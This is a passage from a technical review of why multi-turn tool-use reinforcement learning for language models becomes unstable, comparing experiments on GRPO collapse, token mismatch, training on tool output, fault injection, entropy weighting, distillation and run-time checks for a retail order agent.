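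With these changes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and reached 42.3% on AIME24. Bai and colleagues report results only for all the changes together, so we can't tell which ones mattered. Their task was also easier to stabilise than Xue and colleagues', with at most four rounds of tool use instead of ten. They suggest that models trained on mathematics cope well because their training data usually includes a lot of code.

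Their measurements count against the idea that surprising tool text is harmful in itself. After the first 100 training steps, the share of code that ran without an error declined, yet the reward kept rising. In the finished model, 39.4% of correct answers followed at least one failed execution, and 36.0% of incorrect answers came from attempts in which all the code ran. Error messages are less expected than normal results, at least in Xu and colleagues' tests with order records, yet this model read more of them as training went on and its training did not collapse.

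### Decay that starts before the first tool result

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, attribute the instability mostly to the training method. They studied agents that answer questions with a search engine and tracked the probability the model assigned to correct answers. Updates should make these rewarded answers more likely, but their probability first stagnated and then declined between steps 60 and 120, even though the reward was still rising. After about step 120 it fell sharply, the gradients exploded, and the run collapsed.

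They attribute this to the overlap between correct and failed attempts. Most attempts begin with a search query, and many failed attempts begin with a good one. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of failed attempts found the same documents as the first search in a correct attempt. Training on each failure makes the good query less likely, and this can outweigh the effect of the successes. The effect is stronger when the failed text is improbable, because improbable tokens have larger gradients. As a result, the text in the next batch is less probable, and the decline speeds up.

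The most informative measurement compares the probability of the model's first action, written before any tool result, with that of its second. At the start of training, the first action was more probable, as one would expect if search results make a model less certain. But its probability fell faster, and by about step 110 it was lower than the second action's. Since the first action had no tool result in its context, this fall must have come through updates to the model's parameters.

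Deng and colleagues count tool text as a second factor, because the probability of the model's text fell as the number of search rounds increased. But harder questions may need more rounds, which could produce the same pattern. Deng and colleagues add that PPO, an older method, is comparatively stable in the same setting. PPO trains a second model to estimate, at each point in an attempt, how well the attempt will turn out, so it can assign different amounts of credit to different tokens. If tool results alone caused the collapse, changing how the method assigns credit should make little difference.

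Their remedy is a penalty that applies whenever an update makes an unpenalised action less likely. All four Qwen2.5 models collapsed within 300 training steps without the penalty, and none did with it. The 7-billion-parameter base model's average score on seven question sets rose from 0.350 to 0.480. A weak version of the penalty only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. The penalty's success, like that of the void-turn filter, doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, because the penalty counteracts falling probabilities whatever their cause.

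Some collapses may occur because a few tokens become too likely, rather than because the model's text becomes improbable. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* attributes collapse to sudden spikes in the probability of certain control tokens, which break the structure of tool calls. The underlying skill remained intact.

### Training on tokens the model never sampled

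The software that passes text between the model and its tools can also cause trouble. It converts the model's tokens into text to check for tool calls and extract them. A simple training program then stores the conversation as text and converts it back into tokens for the update. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that several token sequences can spell the same text, but the conversion back always produces the same one. If the model wrote "Hello" as "Hel" and "lo", the software may turn it into the single token "Hello". The update then changes the probability of a token the model never sampled.

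LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes two further ways for the text to change:

- The software may reformat a tool call. The model writes `{"name":"bash"}`, and the next prompt contains `{"name": "bash"}` with an added space.
- Some chat formats delete the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives. One agent program, Terminus-2, returns terminal output as user messages, so each result can erase reasoning that the model had in its context when it acted.

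These errors could look just like drift. Suppose the model gives the compact version of a tool call a probability of 99% and the version with the space 1%. After reformatting, the training software computes the gradient for a token with a probability of 1%. The square root in Xue and colleagues' formula is then 1.40, almost its maximum, although the model wrote the likely version. This could happen at every tool call, so the number of improbable tokens would grow with the number of turns. A researcher who plotted these probabilities might conclude that the tool results had disturbed the model.

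Converted tokens can't directly explain the nonsense in Xue and colleagues' transcripts, because the conversion changes how a text divides into tokens, not what it says. It could contribute indirectly if many wrong updates damaged the model. Hugging Face mentions unexplained spikes in the training loss as a typical symptom. But neither Hugging Face nor LMSYS compares training runs with and without the error, so it isn't clear how much instability the error causes.

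*Miles v0.1* (2026) and vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* both recommend keeping the model's original tokens in one growing sequence and never converting them back from text. The software adds only the tokens of each new tool result, and it records each token's source as it goes so that the loss mask is exact. *Miles v0.1* describes a training system that works this way, and *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that returns the exact tokens to developers who would otherwise receive only text.

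For this to work, adding a tool result must not change how the chat format writes earlier messages. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 passed. Qwen3's format puts an empty reasoning section before the latest assistant message and removes it when a tool result follows. The test covers only results that arrive as tool messages, so a format that passes may still delete reasoning when results arrive as user messages.

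Agents that summarise their own history are harder to handle because, once a summary replaces earlier turns, the context contains a conversation the model never produced. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last summary as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. This is sound, but it may leave only a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands to train on.

### Different probabilities for the same token

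Even if the tokens match exactly, their probabilities may differ. Most training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute updates. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order calculations differently. Yao, Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the training off-policy, because the text is sampled from slightly different probabilities than those used to compute the update.

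The differences are usually tiny. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference in probability, but the difference reached 1.0 for a few tokens, meaning one program gave a token a probability near 1 while the other gave it a probability near 0.

Improbable tokens are more sensitive to such errors. If rounding raises a token's logit by 0.1, a probability of 0.9 rises to about 0.909, an increase of 1%, while a probability of 0.01 rises to about 0.011, an increase of 10%. So if tool results lead a model to sample more improbable tokens, they will also widen the gap between the two programs' probabilities. The drift that Xue and colleagues describe and the mismatch between programs could reinforce each other.

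Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on SimpleTIR, came to suspect this mismatch after four runs with Qwen3-14B-Base crashed and the standard fixes failed. In these runs, described in *When Speed Kills Stability*, the model was learning to solve problems with tools over several turns. Some of the crashed runs used all 1,024 trajectories of a batch in one update. If the software also passed over each batch only once, the current model was the one that had written the text, so every importance ratio was 1 and the unlimited ratio in the gradient formula can't explain those crashes. Liu and colleagues have since limited their claims to the runs that support them, so the mismatch is better treated as a plausible cause than as an established one.

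*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects by writing the full correction as a product:

current probability / sampling program's probability = update ratio × mismatch ratio

The update ratio compares the current model with the model that wrote the text, using the training program for both. The mismatch ratio compares the training program with the program that generated the text, using the model that wrote it for both. Multiplying each token's contribution by the mismatch ratio corrects for the difference in that token's probability given the earlier text, but not for the difference in the probability of reaching that text. For an agent, the earlier text includes its tool calls and their results, so the correction is incomplete.

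Yao, Liu and colleagues use a version of this correction that caps the ratio, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate. They list REINFORCE++, the algorithm that Bai and colleagues used, among the projects that have verified the correction for training with tools. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead attributes the mismatch partly to the training itself. The size of the mismatch depended on how the model's parameters had changed, and smaller updates reduced it. A growing mismatch before a crash may therefore be a symptom of instability as well as a cause.

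### Measuring tokens before and after tool results

If tool results cause the instability, it should appear first in the text that follows them. To check this, Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) computes the same statistics separately for text written before and after tool calls. For each token, it takes the absolute value of the log-ratio of the token's probabilities under the current model and a reference model, then tracks the 95th percentile of these values instead of their average.

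Suppose a batch contains 1,000 of the model's tokens, and 100 of them come after a tool result. Ten of those 100 have become 20 times more likely than under the reference model, and the probabilities of the other 990 tokens are unchanged.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Average log-ratio, all tokens | 0.03 nats |
| 95th percentile, all tokens | 0 |
| 95th percentile, tokens after a tool result | 3.0 nats |
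| Effective sample size | 284 of 1,000 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give an equally precise estimate. The ten tokens have so much weight that the batch's effective sample size is less than a third of its actual number of tokens. This problem is visible in the percentile for tokens after a tool result, but not in the average or the percentile over all tokens.

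Microsoft reports this pattern in a small experiment with an open model. The 95th percentile grew steadily after tool results but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts. Average loss, reward and entropy stayed normal over the same period. Microsoft's explanation is that tool results put the model in situations where its actions have low probability under the reference model, so small changes to the model produce large ratios.

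Tokens after a tool result also come later in the trajectory, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool's text from that of position. More direct evidence is that the extreme ratios mostly stopped growing when the experiment restricted what the tools could return. Unlike the void-turn filter and the penalty on falling probabilities, this restriction changed the inserted text itself. But the restricted output may also have been shorter or made the tasks easier, and Microsoft describes the experiments as short and limited in scale.

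## What makes agents cope better with inserted text?

Restricting what a tool can return makes an agent's input more regular, but a developer can't rewrite every web page or error message the agent will read. Most remedies researchers have tested therefore change the model's training. Some teach the model to predict tool output or give it practice with faults, and others change how much it learns from the text that follows a tool call. Developers who can't retrain a model can still add checks around it.

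### Training on tool output

Developers usually mask tool results in supervised fine-tuning as well as in reinforcement learning. A deployed agent never writes tool results, so there seems to be no reason to learn to predict them. *Don't Mask the Environment* tests that assumption. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal sessions recorded from another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. One version of each model learned to predict only the agent's text, and the other also learned to predict the terminal's output. Both minimise the same loss with a different weight λ:

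loss = −(Σ log P(agent's tokens) + λ Σ log P(output tokens)) / (number of agent's tokens + λ × number of output tokens)

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary masking, while setting it to 1 counts both kinds of token equally. Terminal output already made up about 45% of the sessions, so training on it required no extra data.

Both versions then went through the same GRPO training, with tool output masked, so the experiment isn't evidence against masking in reinforcement learning. Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning doesn't penalize failed attempts, and every output in the sessions correctly shows what a terminal returned after a command.

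On 300 sessions held back from training, the masked model predicted terminal output worse than the original model at most positions. The model trained on output predicted it better, including error lines and shell prompts. The researchers also compared the training updates from command tokens with those from output tokens. The updates pointed in similar directions at first (a cosine similarity of 0.83) but were unrelated after 10 to 20 training steps, so learning to write commands soon stopped helping the model predict their results.

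The table shows success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after reinforcement learning.

| Model and number of attempts | Output masked in fine-tuning | Trained on output |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, one attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 4B, at least one success in 16 | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8B, one attempt | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| 8B, at least one success in 16 | 23.6% | 27.0% |

At 4B, training on output helped throughout, and on a separate set of code-editing tasks it raised the success rate of single attempts from 9.7% to 13.9%. At 8B, it slightly lowered the success rate of single attempts on Terminal-Bench but increased the number of tasks solved over 16 attempts. Both 8B differences are just under two standard errors, which account for random variation between attempts but not between training runs. This trade may suit a programming agent whose attempts a test suite can check, but it would not suit the agent handling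 James Li's order, which gets one attempt and may be unable to undo a mistake.

After reinforcement learning, the two 8B versions predicted the start of a command with about equal certainty. The version trained on output made less certain predictions for the later tokens, which often specify options and file paths. In one task, it tried different memory settings until a virtual machine started. The average difference was small, though. Entropy over the command tokens was 0.320 for this version and 0.312 for the masked version.

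Higher entropy alone doesn't explain the benefit. A model fine-tuned on commands paired with output from other sessions had nearly the same command entropy as one fine-tuned on correct output, but it solved only 3.7% of tasks in one attempt, compared with 7.9%. It also repeated the same command after 76% of errors, compared with 52%. However, a model trained on unrelated production logs in place of the output also reached 7.9%. The paper reports no results after reinforcement learning for either control, so it doesn't establish that learning the consequences of commands made the later training more effective.

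The study's closest measure of how agents respond to a tool result is how often they repeat a command after an error. Reinforcement learning cut this from more than half of errors to less than 1%, whether or not fine-tuning had included the output. The agents seem to have learned from the rewards to change course after an error.

### Practising with faults

In robotics, domain randomisation means varying the simulated surroundings during training, so that real conditions are less likely to be new to the robot. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (*AgentRobustBench*, 2026) apply the idea to tool use. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by GRPO on about 4,000 examples, altering each in one of 16 ways. Some alterations added typing errors or rephrased the request, while others added similar tools or misleading descriptions of a tool's cost and speed.

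The researchers left errors from running a tool out of the training and used them only in the test. In the test, the agent's first tool call returned a fault, such as a timeout or malformed data, and a program scored the agent's next turn. The accuracies below are calculated from the published baseline for 199 requests and the average drop for each kind of fault.

| Test condition | Before this training | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on altered examples |
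|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Similar tools added | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading tool descriptions | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Error after the first call | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Part of the gain carried over to errors the model had not seen in training. But ordinary training had made the model worse at handling these errors, so more than half of the 8.9-point difference between the last two columns only makes up for that loss. Supervised training on ordinary examples did much more damage, leaving a model of the same size able to respond correctly to only about 2% of errors. Examples in which tools always work may teach a model not to expect errors.

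A second test of transfer gave a similar result. Training with altered requests and added tools, but no misleading descriptions, raised accuracy on misleading descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3%, so practice with other faults alone gave roughly a third of that gain.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement on errors to persistence. Across 1,194 tests with an error, the agent gave up without another call about 240 times, down from 380. Wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462. Persistence helps in this test because the error appears only once and a correct second call always earns full credit. In a real shop, a refund request that times out may still have gone through, so sending it again could pay the customer twice.

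None of the faults was a well-formed record with a false value, so the results can't show whether this training would help with a false "pending". The experiment also tested only single requests on a small model, and it measured accuracy and types of failure, not probabilities.

### Filtering failures and using entropy

*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAO-RL, which drops an attempt from training if its answer is wrong and none of its code ran successfully. It keeps attempts that recovered from an error, so the model still gets some practice with faults. It also drops questions that the model always or never answered correctly, although the rewards on those questions would have no effect on training under GRPO anyway.

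The second part of the method concerns uncertain tokens after tool calls. ARPO tries more continuations when entropy rises after a tool result. TAO-RL instead selects the 20% of tokens after tool calls with the highest entropy and changes their advantage:

A′ = A × (1 + a × z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the token's entropy exceeds the average, and a is 0.01. For a token two standard deviations above the average, an advantage of 1.73 becomes 1.76, and in a failed attempt, an advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.59. The formula therefore strengthens both the encouragement and the discouragement of uncertain choices, although Cao and colleagues describe it as a bonus for exploration.

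The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts for Qwen2.5-7B with a Python interpreter.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.6% | 10.4% | 42.1% |
| SimpleTIR's void-turn filter | 33.3% | 21.0% | 77.5% |
| TAO-RL's filter alone | 29.2% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| TAO-RL's filter and entropy rule | 35.4% | 24.0% | 78.8% |

Most of the improvement came from filtering, and the new filter alone was no better overall than SimpleTIR's. Adding the entropy rule raised scores by another 1.9 to 6.3 percentage points. That is a large effect for a small change in the advantages, and each AIME has only 30 problems, so repeated training runs would help rule out chance. The rule's strength also matters, because scores fell substantially on every test when a was 0.1.

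The comparison with SimpleTIR also depends on the training settings. Xue and colleagues reported 50.5% on AIME 2024 for SimpleTIR with the same base model, far above the 33.3% in this reproduction. TAO-RL also takes more compute to run because its answers were 18% longer than SimpleTIR's with Qwen2.5-7B and 47% longer with Qwen3-4B.

### Learning from a teacher after a wrong tool call

On-policy distillation trains a small student model on text it generates. A larger teacher model computes token probabilities for the same text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Each token therefore gets its own training signal, whereas GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt.

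The teacher's advice may become less reliable after the student makes a mistake. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 trajectories and found that the gap between student and teacher widened sharply after wrong tool calls but gradually in reasoning without tools. The teacher's entropy also rose and varied more in the later steps of trajectories with errors. A wrong call can put the student in a situation the teacher would rarely have reached, and the teacher must then predict what follows.

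Their method, also called SOD, measures the gap d at each step between two tool results. It averages the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the student's tokens. The paper defines each step's weight as a product of ratios between consecutive gaps, but most of the terms cancel. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the weight is

w = the smaller of (d at the first step / d at this step) and (1 + δ)

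where δ limits how far the weight can rise. If the gap is 0.2 at the first step, 0.8 after a wrong call and 0.25 once the student has recovered, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.8. The teacher's influence therefore returns when the student gets back on track. One weakness is that everything depends on the first step. If the gap is already 0.8 there, a later gap of 0.8 gets full weight.

Zhong and colleagues tested the rule with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a version of Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The scores are averages over four tests of mathematics, science and programming.

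| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 25.4% |
| GRPO and distillation, equal weight at every step | 34.7% |
| GRPO and distillation, none after the first wrong tool call | 31.9% |
| GRPO and distillation, weight shrinking by a fixed factor after the first wrong call | 37.1% |
| SOD | 43.0% |

Ignoring the teacher after the first wrong call was worse than trusting it equally throughout. Much of the text after an error must therefore still be useful for learning. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that correct answers often followed a failed execution.

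Text length, as well as wrong tool calls, may contribute to the teacher's growing uncertainty. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* that a teacher's predictions become less confident as the student's text gets longer. Trajectories with many wrong calls are probably longer too, so comparing trajectories of equal length would help separate the two effects. SOD could work either way because its weights depend on the gap, not its cause.

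A drawback of distillation is that the teacher has to process everything the student writes. The tests cover only Qwen3 models with a Python interpreter, so the benefit might differ for web searches or database records.

### When average divergence hides a change in behaviour

Distillation can also change how often an agent uses tools. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *Diagnosing and Calibrating Tool-Call Boundary Drift in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a student with two teachers, one for tool calls and one for direct answers. With the standard method, the student called tools more often both when a call was needed and when it should have answered directly. In the retail example, the agent might look up an order when the customer has only asked about the store's policy, which is already in the context.

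Average divergence did not clearly show this. Another version of the paper, *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026), compares the Jensen–Shannon divergence per token in tool calls and direct answers. With the standard method, the ratio was 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.43. The intervals for three modified methods also included 1. Each estimate came from only 31 pairs of samples, so the intervals are too wide to rule out a real imbalance.

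Even with more samples, an average over many tokens can hide a large shift at the token that determines whether the agent calls a tool. Anyone training an agent to cope better with tool results should therefore also count its unnecessary tool calls, since each one adds more inserted text to the context.

### What these experiments measured

A higher task score doesn't show how a remedy changed the agent's response to inserted text. Several of the experiments also measured probabilities, but they compared different things.

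| Experiment | Measured from the model's probabilities | Measured from its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *Don't Mask the Environment* | Surprisal of tool output, entropy, and KL divergence between the model before and after reinforcement learning | Tasks solved, repeated commands |
| Zhou, Yuan and colleagues | Nothing | Accuracy, types of failure |
| Cao and colleagues | Entropy after tool calls, used to adjust training | Accuracy, tool use, length of answers |
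| Zhong and colleagues | Gap between student and teacher, entropy | Accuracy, number of tool calls |
| Shen and colleagues | Divergence in tool calls and direct answers | Necessary and unnecessary tool calls |

The divergences compare two models, or one model at two stages of training. None compares the same model's next action after two versions of a tool result, as Xu and colleagues did with order records. The divergences therefore don't show whether an agent scores better because it trusts true results more, doubts false ones more, or tries again more often. The log-ratios in Microsoft's experiment with restricted tool output have the same limitation.

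A researcher could repeat the test with "processed" and "pending" before and after training to see what a remedy changed. If the remedy is useful, the agent should still act differently on the two words when the record is reliable, but should become more likely to check the record when other evidence contradicts it.

### Checks at run time

Changing how a model samples is the easiest adjustment without retraining, but it may achieve little. *Don't Mask the Environment* raised the masked model's temperature from 0.60 to 0.64, which gave it the same average entropy as the model trained on output. Its success rates changed by at most 0.7 percentage points, and it solved no additional tasks.

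Zhou, Yuan and colleagues suggest sampling several answers and comparing them, but leave this for future work. Comparing samples can correct random mistakes, but not a mistake that the same false result causes in most samples. In the earlier example, the agent had a 90% chance of modifying James Li's order after the false "pending", so a majority vote among five independent samples would choose the modification more than 99% of the time.

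An agent can correct the false result by reading the order again just before changing it. Suppose one lookup in 100 wrongly returns "pending" for a processed order, and the agent stops if two lookups disagree. If lookups fail independently, both are wrong only once in 10,000 cases. If the false status is stored in the database, the second lookup returns it again and doesn't catch the error. A second lookup also catches an order that the warehouse processed during the conversation.

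The HotpotQA and financial-advice experiments support rereading only indirectly, because neither compared agents that had to reread with agents that didn't.

When the database itself may be wrong, the agent needs a source that doesn't depend on it, such as the parcel carrier's tracking service. Checking that source can also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 "pending" records are false, and the carrier's data contradicts 9 of them but also 20 of the 990 true ones. The check would stop 29 orders, about two-thirds of which had correct records. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the agent checks only before an irreversible change, but not if it checks before every reply.

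Warning the agent may not be enough, since warnings rescued only some runs in *Outcome Monitors* and flagging false data did not improve the advice in *Sell Me This Stock*. For an important change, it is therefore safer for the software to refuse the write until the conflict is resolved than to leave the decision to the model. The database can also check the status at the moment of the write to catch any change since the agent's last lookup.

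The agent should also read the order again if a write times out, because the change may have gone through. *AgentRobustBench* would probably count that lookup as a mistake, since it gives full credit only if the agent repeats the correct call on the next turn.
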